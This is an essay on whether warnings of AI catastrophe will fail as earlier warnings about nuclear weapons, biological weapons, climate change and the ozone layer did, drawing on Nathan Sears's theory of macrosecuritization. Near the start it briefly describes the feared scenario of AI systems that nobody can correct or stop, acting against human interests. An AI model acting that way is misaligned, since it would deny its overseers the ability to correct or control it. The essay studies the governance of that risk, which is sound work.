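# Will warnings of AI catastrophe fail as earlier warnings about human survival did?

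## What macrosecuritization means and what would count as failure

In international relations theory, macrosecuritization is the process by which political leaders, and the people whose consent they need, come to accept that a danger threatens something larger than a single state and justifies measures outside normal politics. In its widest form, the danger threatens all of humanity. The term comes from Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver's *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears later used it to ask why states so often fail to act on dangers to human survival, and he counted artificial intelligence (AI) among the failures.

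The warning about AI is that companies may build systems so capable that nobody can correct or stop them if they act against human interests, and that this could lead to human extinction. Securitization theory covers how such a warning gains or loses acceptance and what states do next, but not whether the warning is true.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Older theories of security mostly took threats as given. Under these theories, an army on the border endangered a state whether or not anyone said so. From the late 1980s, the researchers who became known as the Copenhagen School asked instead how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue, and what that status allows a government to do.

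E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, a chapter from an introductory textbook, uses French counter-terrorism policy in 2015 as its worked example. After the Paris attacks of 13 November, President François Hollande declared that France was at war with an army of jihadists. He said that the Islamic State group threatened the whole world, and he announced border controls and a state of emergency. In the theory's terms, Hollande was the securitizing actor, someone with enough standing to be heard when he names a danger. His speech was a securitizing move, which is the claim before anyone has accepted it. Islamic State was the threat. The referent object, the thing said to need protection, was the French people and their way of life. The audience was the citizens and legislators whose acceptance Hollande needed. The extraordinary measures were the security forces' new domestic powers and more French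 strikes in Syria.

In a move of this kind, the speaker usually describes a danger to survival, warns that it will soon be too late, and offers a way out. The move becomes securitization only if the audience agrees.

Scholars who analyse the French case in this way accept that Islamic State existed and killed people, but ask why this danger received emergency treatment when comparable ones did not. According to E-IR, groups such as the IRA claimed more victims in Western Europe in the 1970s and 1980s than Islamist terrorists have in recent times. Work on the geopolitics of AI, including *High vs. Low AGI*, also uses the vocabulary of securitization. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk from AI as a series of securitizing moves that attract political attention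 and regulatory resources.

The audience is the least developed part of the theory. In its main book, from 1998, the Copenhagen School argues that an issue becomes securitized only when the audience accepts it as such, but *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the literature, finds the book vague about how anyone would recognise acceptance. E-IR's example has the same weakness, since the chapter infers French acceptance from the strikes and the emergency decree, without separate evidence of what French citizens thought. One scholar has proposed a change of policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees, and the proposal doesn't specify how large a change is enough.

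A warning also has more than one audience. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but still obtained Parliament's agreement. The review therefore separates moral support from a formal mandate, and advises researchers to look for the "enabling audience", the one that empowers somebody to act. Voters can lend moral support to a halt in AI development, but only governments and legislatures can order one.

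People may be less likely to accept warnings about a familiar technology. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) proposes that people resist alarm about technologies they use because their own experience competes with the abstract story of a threat, while they show little such resistance when the technology is remote. AI is both familiar and remote, because people who draft letters with a chatbot hear warnings about systems far more capable than the one they use.

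### Why humanity is a hard thing to defend

For its first two decades the theory dealt mainly with states and nations. According to Buzan and Wæver, this was because groups of that size easily cast one another as threats, and because it is difficult to find an audience for claims about the security of individuals or of the world as a whole. In a 2009 article, they looked at what the school had missed above the level of the state. A macrosecuritization, as they describe it, is an overarching claim that organises many smaller ones. During the Cold War, for example, governments presented local conflicts as episodes in the struggle between East and West. The global war on terror is another of their examples.

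Neither example had humanity as its referent object, the thing to be protected. In the Cold War, each bloc defended itself against the other, so macrosecuritization can divide the world as well as unite it. Sears studied the rarer case in which the claim is made on behalf of all humanity.

Lewis-Jones, in *The Competing Securitisation Moves of Nuclear Deterrence and Humanity’s Survival*, quotes Buzan and Wæver on attempts to make humankind the referent object, first over nuclear annihilation and later over the environment. They wrote that such appeals had "rarely been able to compete with the middle-scale", meaning states and nations, but thought this might change with international circumstances.

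Part of the difficulty is that nobody can declare a state of emergency for humanity, as a French president can for France. Sears's theory starts from this problem. According to the abstract of his dissertation, reproduced in the obituary *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world body has both the authority and the capabilities to "speak" and "do security" for humanity. The secretary-general of the United Nations can speak but cannot compel a nuclear power to disarm. The decision therefore falls to the most powerful states, each of which already has its own population to protect.

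In *Existential security*, a response to Sears's work, Hobson and Corry (2023) trace the modern concept of security to the national security institutions that grew up from around 1940, above all in the United States, and to the "us and them" thinking that came with them. They doubt that the language of national security will work the same way when applied to the whole planet. They also distinguish a threat, which is looming and would cause harm through a direct causal chain, from a risk, which concerns the conditions under which harm might occur later. Loss of control of AI looks more like a risk in this sense. Even *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which proposes a reporting system for AI incidents, introduces loss of control as more speculative than the use of AI in a cyber-attack on infrastructure.

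Another problem is who gets to say what humanity is and what it needs. Hobson and Corry warn that a powerful state or a security elite could pursue its own interests and call them the interests of the species. Sears knew the objection, and in a 2020 message he admitted to "papering-over difference" in the attempt to create a single humanity. The message is printed in *Nathan Sears*, a tribute by a colleague at Cambridge (Belfield 2023). The worry is practical as well as moral, because a government that hears its main rival appeal to the common good of mankind has some reason to suspect a trick, and the suspicion alone can prevent agreement.

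### Sears and the two accounts of the danger

Sears taught international relations in Quito for four years before returning to Canada for his doctorate, and spent a year researching foreign policy for the Canadian government. He defended his dissertation at the University of Toronto in October 2022, as Lecavalier (2023) records in the introduction to a memorial collection. He meant to turn it into a book. On 15 March 2023 he presented a paper at a conference in Montreal on why states fail to securitize existential threats to humanity. He died in a fire there the next day, aged 35.

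Its central idea is that two accounts of the same danger compete for leaders' attention. In humanity securitization, the technology itself threatens everyone, and states must restrain themselves together. In national securitization, the threat is a rival state, and the nation must stay ahead of it. The two accounts differ as follows when applied to AI.

| | Humanity securitization | National securitization |
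|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | All of humanity | The nation |
| Where the threat comes from | AI that people cannot control, whoever builds it | A rival state that gains the lead in AI |
| What states must do | Hold back together, for example through a joint halt or international control | Build faster than the rival and keep the technology out of its hands |

The bottom row shows why Sears thought the choice of account so important. Both accounts can start from the belief that AI is enormously powerful, but they recommend nearly opposite policies. If a country holds back while its rival does not, it has behaved well under the first account and recklessly under the second. Sears (2020) had already argued in *Existential security* that a national security frame could make threats to humanity worse.

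The dissertation names three conditions that affect which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power among states is, how much each account's domestic advocates influence decision-makers, and what political leaders believe about the danger. When these conditions favour the national account, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the common danger, and macrosecuritization fails.

In practice the two accounts are less separate than they look in the table. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) describes them as often intertwined, and Belfield draws from Sears's work the lesson that a nation cannot survive unless humanity does. A leader could accept that lesson and still conclude that the safest course is to win. The accounts differ in whether they put restraint or advantage first when the two conflict.

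### Three tests for failure

Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as a process with several parts. An actor who can reasonably claim to speak with legitimacy presents an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action. States then fail to respond in a way "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger". The definition treats every insufficient response alike, whether governments ignored the warning or believed it and did too little. Those are different failures with different remedies, and Sears's own emphasis on agreement among the great powers suggests where to divide them. The result is three tests:

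1. Somebody with standing gave a credible warning of a threat to humanity and proposed a way out.
2. The great powers accepted the warning.
3. They took measures sufficient to reduce the danger.

A case that passes only the first test, or only the first two, is a macrosecuritization failure. If it does not pass the first, it does not count as a failure, because there was no serious attempt.

The second test depends on which states count as great powers. In a separate paper, Sears proposed defining a great power as a state whose own capabilities could threaten all of humanity. He measured eight leading states against this standard on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and found that only the United States, China and Russia met it. The test also depends on what counts as acceptance. Sears was looking for agreement that the danger to humanity takes precedence over other concerns. A president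 who calls AI dangerous but then orders a race to develop it has not accepted the warning in that sense.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which the great powers negotiated between 1968 and 1972, passes two tests and fails the third. Sears placed biological weapons among the dangers on which the great powers reached agreement, but the Soviet Union then cheated. Belfield points out that it built the largest biological weapons programme in history, the only one whose capacity came close to that of nuclear weapons, and he questions whether the convention should count as a success at all. Treaty commitments are a more workable basis for the second test than leaders' private beliefs, because they are public and private beliefs are hard to establish. The case therefore passes the second test even if Soviet leaders never accepted the warning, and whether states kept their commitments is judged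 under the third.

How many past attempts count as successes depends on how strictly one applies the third test. Sears counted nuclear proliferation as an issue on which the great powers had agreed to act. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, judge that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They attribute this to policy makers who work within a system of states and tend to "eternalize" such threats. The disagreement is partly about what counts as success. A treaty that slows the spread of nuclear weapons reduces the danger without removing existing arsenals. Sears's definition requires a response that reduces the danger and also ensures the security of humankind, which is much harder. Reduction is the fairer standard for AI, because hardly any policy could ensure the security of the whole species.

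The third test also requires a view of how large the danger is, which securitization theory does not supply. The theorist Rita Floyd, whom Lewis-Jones quotes, complains that scholars who study only how threats are constructed tend to ignore whether those threats are real. This problem is manageable for biological weapons, since nobody doubts that anthrax kills. But the size of the danger from loss of control of AI is disputed, so the test has to be conditional: if those giving the warning are right, would the measures that states have taken make the catastrophe noticeably less likely?

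Macrosecuritization can fail even if the danger shrinks. Engineers might find a reliable way to control advanced systems, or the technology might stall, and people would be safer although no government had acted on the warning. Under Sears's definition, that would still be a macrosecuritization failure. Ordinary legislation is harder to classify. If warnings about AI led parliaments to pass safety laws through normal procedures, and the laws worked, states would have responded sufficiently without any of the extraordinary measures the warnings called for.

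## What happened with nuclear, biological, ozone and climate threats

According to the abstract in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears examined three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972) and artificial intelligence (from 2014). He looked more briefly at several others, including climate change, the ozone layer and nuclear winter. Historians know how the older cases ended and much of what governments thought in private, so those cases can show which obstacles to look for with AI.

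### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

Scientists warned about nuclear weapons before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took his fear of a post-war arms race to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021). By mid-1945, scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, were also warning the government. After Hiroshima they formed groups to campaign for international control. Some officials shared their fear. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, warned President Truman that an uncontrolled arms race would probably end in a "disaster of civilization", according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026). The case easily passes the first test, because the people giving the warning had built the weapon and had a plan for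 avoiding the race.

Within months, ideas that would normally have seemed naive became official policy. Zaidi and Dafoe, quoted in BlueDot's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, name two conditions that make this possible: a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In December 1945 the Soviet Union accepted an American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy, but insisted that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. This mattered because, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, while the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

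Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that drew up the American position. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power authority, led its board of consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied the board's main idea. Their plan, the Department of State's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium mines, run or supervise the plants that could make bomb material, and license peaceful uses to individual states.

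The consultants saw no prospect of security in outlawing the weapons if the only controls were inspection and similar police methods, according to a sentence quoted in HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*. Inspectors at a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended to do with the material, but if no state could lawfully run such a plant, finding one would be warning enough. The authority also had to do advanced research, because officials who only enforced rules would not recognise new dangers. The scheme depended on uranium being rare, as experts then believed it was. By the 1950s prospectors had found plenty of it, and Summerscales notes that control of the mines was no longer workable.

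Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added penalties. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would start to dismantle its weapons only after the control system was in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have to admit foreign inspectors and give up its bomb project while the United States still had the bomb. It would also lose the veto that protected it in a body where, as the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis tells Summerscales, it believed the Americans had an unfair advantage.

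Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with the opposite sequence. States would first ban the possession, production and use of nuclear weapons, and only then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed. This would have required the United States to destroy its arsenal before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building one. Under either proposal, one side would have borne most of the risk of being cheated during the first stage.

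Neither government changed its position over the next six months. According to the Department of Energy, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference or control. The United States was sending soldiers home, and its officials saw the bomb as protection against the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on the plan on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had effectively failed.

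Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By mid-1946, when Baruch made his speech, the American administration had already given up whatever hope it had. Oppenheimer later called the Baruch Plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* describes the plan as an early, serious attempt at control, though that description fits the consultants' work better than the diplomacy that followed.

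A softer plan might also have failed. Summerscales writes that Soviet officials were cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report, but the Department of Energy finds no sign that they ever meant to negotiate seriously. Soviet spies had already obtained information from Los Alamos, and a Soviet bomb project was under way. The diplomat's objection to outside control would also have applied to an international authority that owned mines and plants on Soviet territory. The veto clause made it easier for the Soviets to refuse, but it was probably not the main reason they did. Both governments acknowledged the danger, but neither put it ahead of their rivalry, so the case fails the second test and therefore the third.

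The events of 1946 may be the most useful part of this history for AI. When the leading country proposes joint control, its rival will ask who has to stop first and whether the proposal would make the leader's advantage permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe think AI is harder to control than the bomb because private companies develop it, it already has great economic value, and outsiders can detect a nuclear test more easily than they can check on AI development. Adding to a nuclear arsenal also does less for a state's security once the state can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which further AI progress would do less. But they consider today's great powers less completely opposed than the two blocs of 1946. They also caution that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome.

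Later controls were partial. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, is a weaker version of the authority Oppenheimer wanted, with the power to inspect nuclear facilities but not to own them. Satellites, seismic stations and air sampling eventually let rivals monitor some nuclear activity without entering each other's territory. Lewis-Jones cites Mexico, which helped lead negotiations for a 1967 treaty that keeps nuclear weapons out of Latin America, as an example of a smaller state acting on behalf of humanity. Despite these measures, the superpowers built well over 50,000 nuclear weapons. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, observes that support for a new world order to control the bomb was strongest between 1945 and 1960, and flourished before states had large arsenals to give up.

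### Biological weapons and the treaty the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and keep only defensive research. Britain had proposed a separate treaty on these weapons the year before, so that an agreement would not have to wait for one on chemical weapons, which armies valued more. Scientists played a part too, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who pressed the White House to abandon the programme. In the preamble to the convention that followed, states declare that they are acting "for the sake of all mankind", which is the language of humanity securitization.

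Nixon also had national reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to work, and wind and sunlight make their effects hard to predict, so commanders had little use for them in battle. The United States could already deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A cheap means of mass killing would mostly have helped poorer states threaten richer ones, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing one. Giving up the weapons therefore served both humanity and the national interest. Lewis-Jones argues that efforts to protect humanity will succeed only if states come to see them as serving their own national security, and Nixon's decision fits that argument well.

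The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may hold a veto. One reason for the lack of inspectors was that the Soviet Union resisted inspections on its territory. Another was that Western governments thought the weapons had little value, so they expected to lose little if a rival secretly kept some. The consultants of 1946 had considered even a ban with inspections too weak for atomic weapons.

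Soviet leaders signed the convention but expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the truth only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States that year, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement. They wrongly assumed that the Americans had merely hidden their programme better, and with no inspections on either side, they could not check.

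The convention deserves little credit for the destruction of the United States' stocks, which Nixon ordered and which largely took place before the convention came into force. Nearly every state has since joined, and no government now openly claims a right to these weapons. That is a real achievement, and it may have kept some countries from starting programmes, although nobody can say how many. But on the third test, whether the response was sufficient, the doubts that Belfield raises in *Nathan Sears* are justified. The Soviet Union was the state most determined to have these weapons, and the danger from its programme grew after Moscow had promised to end it.

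The case also shows that military value depends partly on who is judging it. The US government saw almost no use for these weapons, while the Soviet government had tens of thousands of people working on them. An AI agreement could have the same problem if one government regarded a dangerous kind of system as a liability and another saw it as an advantage. Compliance may also be hard to check, as it was with biological weapons. A vaccine factory can resemble a weapons factory, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its owners are training in it.

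### Climate change: a danger that governments accept

Governments acknowledged the danger of climate change in the 1992 United Nations climate convention, which called it "a common concern of humankind" and which the United States, China and Russia all joined. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, almost every state committed to setting a target for its emissions. Yet the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. Climate policy and cheaper solar power have reduced the warming that scientists expect this century, but Deudney, like most observers, thinks the effort still falls short of what is needed.

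Time is part of the explanation, because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries and the politicians who impose the cost of cutting emissions will leave office long before most of the benefit arrives. It is also difficult to declare an emergency that will last for several generations. In Hobson and Corry's terms, climate change has looked more like a risk than a threat for most of this period.

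Cost also held back cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Deep cuts affect heating, transport, farming and steelmaking in every country, and each country benefits from the others' cuts whether or not it makes its own. The companies that stood to lose most were few, rich and well organised, while the people who stood to gain were scattered around the world or not yet born. From 1989, American oil, coal and car companies used a lobby group, the Global Climate Coalition, to cast doubt on the science and oppose binding limits. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries from new limits or seriously harm the American economy. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice.

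The great powers have also not agreed to treat climate change as a matter of international security. The Security Council first debated it in 2007. In December 2021 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate a regular part of the council's work on preventing conflict. India also voted against it, and China abstained. Opponents mainly argued that the subject belonged in other United Nations bodies. *Chinese Macrosecuritization*, a book about China's position in global security debates, examines how China has aligned itself with international appeals about climate change and nuclear weapons, which a government can do without agreeing to any emergency measure.

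Climate change passes the second test only in part, because the great powers have signed treaties that recognise the danger but have not given it priority over their other concerns. It fails the third test. It also fits Sears's two accounts less well than nuclear weapons do, because humanity securitization usually competed mainly with economic growth and less with fear of a rival state. Warnings about AI could face both obstacles at once. The comparison is limited, however, because a halt to the most advanced AI development would first affect a small number of companies, whereas deep cuts in emissions affect almost every household. Climate diplomacy mainly gives reason to check which official statements about AI risk commit a government to substantial sacrifices.

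### Two partial successes

The ozone layer is the clearest case of governments acting in time. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of CFCs, and they later agreed to phase them out. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, had scaled back its search for substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and resumed it when limits seemed likely again, so the prospect of regulation helped to produce the technology that made it affordable. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.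 The ozone layer is slowly recovering, so the case passes all three tests. It counts as only a partial success for macrosecuritization because governments relied more on regulation and ordinary diplomacy than on emergency powers. A similar path for AI would require safer systems that provide most of the same benefits at a bearable cost.

Nuclear winter is a harder case to judge. In 1983 a group of American scientists that included Carl Sagan calculated that smoke from burning cities could block sunlight and cool the planet enough to ruin harvests far from the war. Soviet researchers obtained similar results with their own models. The finding mattered strategically because it meant that a country could destroy its enemy, escape retaliation and still starve. Later models predicted milder cooling, and scientists still argue about its extent. Mikhail Gorbachev said afterwards that the research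 had encouraged him to seek disarmament, and from 1987 the superpowers agreed to large cuts. Those cuts also had other causes, including Soviet economic trouble and widespread public fear of nuclear war. Deudney credits knowledge of the damage to the biosphere with strengthening the case for disarmament from the mid-1980s, but he also describes how arms control has broken down since about 2000. The great powers accepted that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, but they still relied on deterrence, the threat of retaliation, to prevent one. The case passes the first test and parts of the other two. It suggests that evidence about AI would influence governments most if it showed that the winner of a race would also be in danger, and if scientists in rival countries could confirm it independently.

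### How well Sears's three variables explain the results

The first of Sears's three variables is the stability of the distribution of power. When power is shifting, a government that holds back may be weaker later. In 1946 the American monopoly on the bomb was certain to be temporary, and the victors of the war were still contesting the new order in Europe. Restraint was less risky by 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces. They signed their first agreement to limit those forces that year, the same year as the biological convention.

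The second factor is how much influence domestic groups have over the people who must consent to a policy. The atomic scientists had public attention in 1946, but Truman chose Baruch as the negotiator, and Baruch set the terms. Zaidi and Dafoe find that technical experts can do much to shape proposals, although opponents may dismiss them as politically naive. In 1969 few powerful Americans were willing to fight to keep biological weapons. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, officials and scientists had a strong interest in keeping their biological weapons programme, and no free press or legislature could expose them. The fossil fuel industry had comparable influence over climate policy in a far more open political system.

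The third variable is what leaders believed about threats. Truman would not give up American weapons without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, which suggests that he feared a Soviet bomb more than the arms race. Nixon saw little to lose in renouncing germ weapons. This variable is the hardest to test because historians often infer what leaders believed from what they did. If the main evidence that a leader feared his rival is that he refused to cooperate, it is circular to explain the refusal by that fear.

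The three variables leave open how much depends on the technology. In 1972 the balance of power was fairly stable, American leaders were willing to cooperate, and biological weapons had little military value to them. Any of these could explain the Biological Weapons Convention. But in the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban biological weapons altogether and only to limit some of their nuclear forces. The balance of power was the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference, whereas military value can. The Montreal Protocol supports the same explanation. Rivals signed it in 1987, during the Cold War, because neither side lost a military advantage by giving up CFCs.

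Sears's theory can explain some of this. If leaders decide how much a weapon is worth, then military value belongs partly to his third variable, and the opposite judgements the US and Soviet governments made about biological weapons support that reading. But the cost of substitutes and the ease of detecting violations depend largely on the technology, so they need to be considered separately. The table below shows them beside the results of the three tests. Its ratings are broad judgements of each case as it stood when governments were deciding what to do.

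| Case | Tests passed | Main rival account | Military value | Cost of restraint | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1942–1946 | First only | The other power will keep or build the bomb | Very high | High for both sides | Possible only with intrusive access, which the Soviet Union refused |
| Biological weapons, 1968–1972 | First and second | The rival may be cheating | Low to the United States, high to the Soviet Union | Low for the United States | Poor, and the convention provides no inspectors |
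| Climate change | First, and second in part | Economic growth, with fear of losing ground to competitors | Low | Very high and spread across whole economies | Fairly good for national emissions |
| Ozone layer | All three | Cost to industry | Negligible | Moderate, and lower once substitutes arrived | Good, because few companies made CFCs |
| Nuclear winter | First, and second and third in part | Deterrence keeps the nation safe | Very high | High for abolition, lower for cuts | Good for missiles and launchers, poorer for stored warheads |

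## The argument that AI will follow the same course

Sears's third detailed case was AI. He dated it from 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people, and the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. According to the dissertation's abstract and other scholars' summaries, Sears concluded that the great powers had not agreed that AI was a threat to humanity that called for extraordinary action. Belfield reports in *Nathan Sears* that this put AI in the same group as climate change, biodiversity loss and the proposed ban on nuclear weapons. Governments had come to see AI mainly as a source of national supremacy. China published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China.

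Sears defended his dissertation that same month, before the best-known warnings about AI. An open letter asking for a pause in AI development appeared in March 2023, and a statement on the risk of extinction, signed by the heads of leading AI companies, followed in May. His conclusion therefore covered a period when few governments had been pressed to answer such a warning. He planned a paper on AI and great-power politics, with scenarios he called "Superintelligence" and "Doomsday Machine", but died before writing it. Anyone extending his conclusion to the later warnings has to reconstruct the argument.

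### The premises

The argument can be set out as follows:

1. States protect humanity from a threat to its survival only when the great powers agree that the threat matters more than their rivalry.
2. The great powers do not reach that agreement when national securitization prevails, that is, when their leaders treat a rival state as the main danger.
3. Several conditions favour national securitization of AI: the rivalry between the United States and China, the power that leaders expect AI to bring, the limited authority of the people giving the warning, and weak pressure from voters and legislators.
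4. Nothing peculiar to AI outweighs those conditions.

If all four premises are true, the warnings will probably not lead states to noticeably reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. The conclusion is probable rather than certain because premise 3 lists conditions that favour an outcome but don't guarantee it. Sears argued for premises 1 and 2 in general terms, and premise 3 applies his three variables to AI. Premise 4 usually goes unstated, but any forecast from past cases depends on it.

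Premise 1 is too strong. Nixon gave up American biological weapons before any treaty required it, which removed part of the danger. A more careful version would say that lasting protection usually needs agreement, because one power can undo the safety gained when another disarms, as the Soviet Union did with its own germ weapons. Companies and ordinary laws might also reduce the danger from AI while the great powers still disagree. If good evidence showed that the risk had fallen a long way and stayed low during that disagreement, even the more careful version would be false.

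Premise 2 depends on the two accounts of the danger leading to different policies, and there is some evidence that they do. For *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded 25 texts from American government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and counted how often pairs of themes occurred together. The theme of an adversary occurred with militarization 18 times and with regulation once. The theme of catastrophe occurred with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. But one government can use both kinds of language. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mostly about risk and regulation, while texts from other parts of the government described threats and adversaries. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the national and global accounts are "not necessarily mutually exclusive", although competition between states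 can undermine the coordination that a global danger requires. Their counts measure what American speakers emphasised, not what persuaded anyone, and don't cover how Chinese leaders talk.

The history of nuclear weapons fits premise 2 less well. In 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union regarded each other as the main danger, yet they agreed on a treaty to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the treaty became possible once each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both stood to gain from limiting the weapon's spread. In that case, national security reasoning led them towards agreement. Premise 2 can still be true only if it concerns how leaders see each particular issue, here AI, rather than how they see each other in general. It would be false if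 Washington and Beijing agreed on a limit on AI and both kept it while each still treated AI mainly as a contest with the other.

Later evidence can settle much of premise 3, since rivalry, authority and public pressure all change over time. The expected power of AI is the least straightforward of the four conditions, because it supports both accounts. *Apocalyptic imaginaries*, a comparison of how people discuss nuclear weapons and military AI, finds that they describe both either as superweapons that could bring catastrophe or as essential to national survival. Premise 3 would be false if American and Chinese leaders came to see the most capable systems as a liability to their owners, or if those giving the warning gained enough influence at home to change what governments do.

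### What nine cases can support

The forecast rests on ten attempts to protect humanity that Sears examined. One of them was AI, which cannot be evidence about its own future, so nine remain. He counted four of these as at least partial successes: nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter, biological weapons and the ozone layer. The five failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency and biodiversity loss. Even if everyone accepted this count, five failures in nine attempts would not justify much confidence about a tenth.

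Belfield questions Sears's count of four successes in nine attempts. He doubts that the Biological Weapons Convention was a success, and counting it as a failure would leave only three. He also suggests that Sears overlooked a success, the control of anti-ballistic missiles, which the superpowers limited by treaty in 1972. Adding that case and still counting the convention as a success would make five successes in ten attempts. But the United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, so whether that case counts as a success depends on the year of the count.

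The nine cases also overlap. Four concern nuclear weapons, and two, global warming and the climate emergency, were separate political campaigns about the same physical problem. Together the nine cases cover only five dangers: nuclear weapons, biological weapons, ozone depletion, climate change and the loss of biodiversity. With so few, changing one disputed judgement can turn a mostly discouraging record into a mixed one.

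Sears studied dangers that somebody had already presented as a threat to all of humanity, and problems that scientists or regulators handle early may never reach that stage. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California, without any great power having to put its rivalry aside. Leaving out such episodes makes failure look more common than it is among dangerous technologies in general. But this bias matters less for AI, because the warnings about AI have already reached the stage at which Sears's cases begin.

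Humanity survived every one of those attempts, including the failures, but nobody would be here to study them if it had not. The record is therefore evidence about how governments respond to warnings, but not about how dangerous it is to ignore one.

Studying particular cases closely is more informative than counting them. A historian can follow the internal reasoning of both governments in 1946 and see fear of the rival influencing one decision after another. This supports the view that Sears identified a real obstacle, but nine overlapping cases cannot reliably show how often that obstacle is decisive.

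### How far the nuclear comparison reaches

Much of the pessimism about AI comes from comparisons with nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works repeatedly mention the private developers and the difficulty of monitoring that Zaidi and Dafoe noted. They also repeatedly mention that AI is software with uses throughout the economy and that it changes faster than institutions do. Several add that no event has created agreement about the dangers of AI as the bombing of Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons.

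That last contrast may be overstated. Matthew Rendall, in *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), builds on Sears to explain why states adopted the bomb and never gave it up. He argues that in the 1940s people disagreed about whether nuclear weapons were an existential threat. In his summary, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, he describes Truman as only half persuaded by the case for international control and doubts that Stalin ever considered it. If he is right, today's disagreement about AI resembles 1946 more closely than critics of the comparison suppose. However, Rendall says only that his account may "possibly" apply to AI.

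Most of the differences critics list would make AI harder to govern than the bomb. They weaken the comparison, but they give no reason to expect a better result. To refute premise 4, critics need to identify a difference that would make a better result more likely.

Two features of AI might make a joint limit easier to reach than it was for nuclear weapons. The first is hardware. The most capable systems need large numbers of advanced chips, which are physical objects that few companies can make, and several of the works that Hatz reviews treat them as a counterpart to uranium. Baker argues that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one, provided that governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance. However, chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation, and a finished model can be copied once somebody has stolen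 or released it. The second feature is timing. The plans of 1946 failed partly because of disputes over who would disarm first, but no state yet has a superintelligent system to give up. Neither Washington nor Beijing can be sure of winning a race to build one, so both might prefer that nobody did. This difference is smaller than it looks, since the country with the better chips and models would still have a lead to protect. A joint limit that succeeded because of either feature would refute premise 4.

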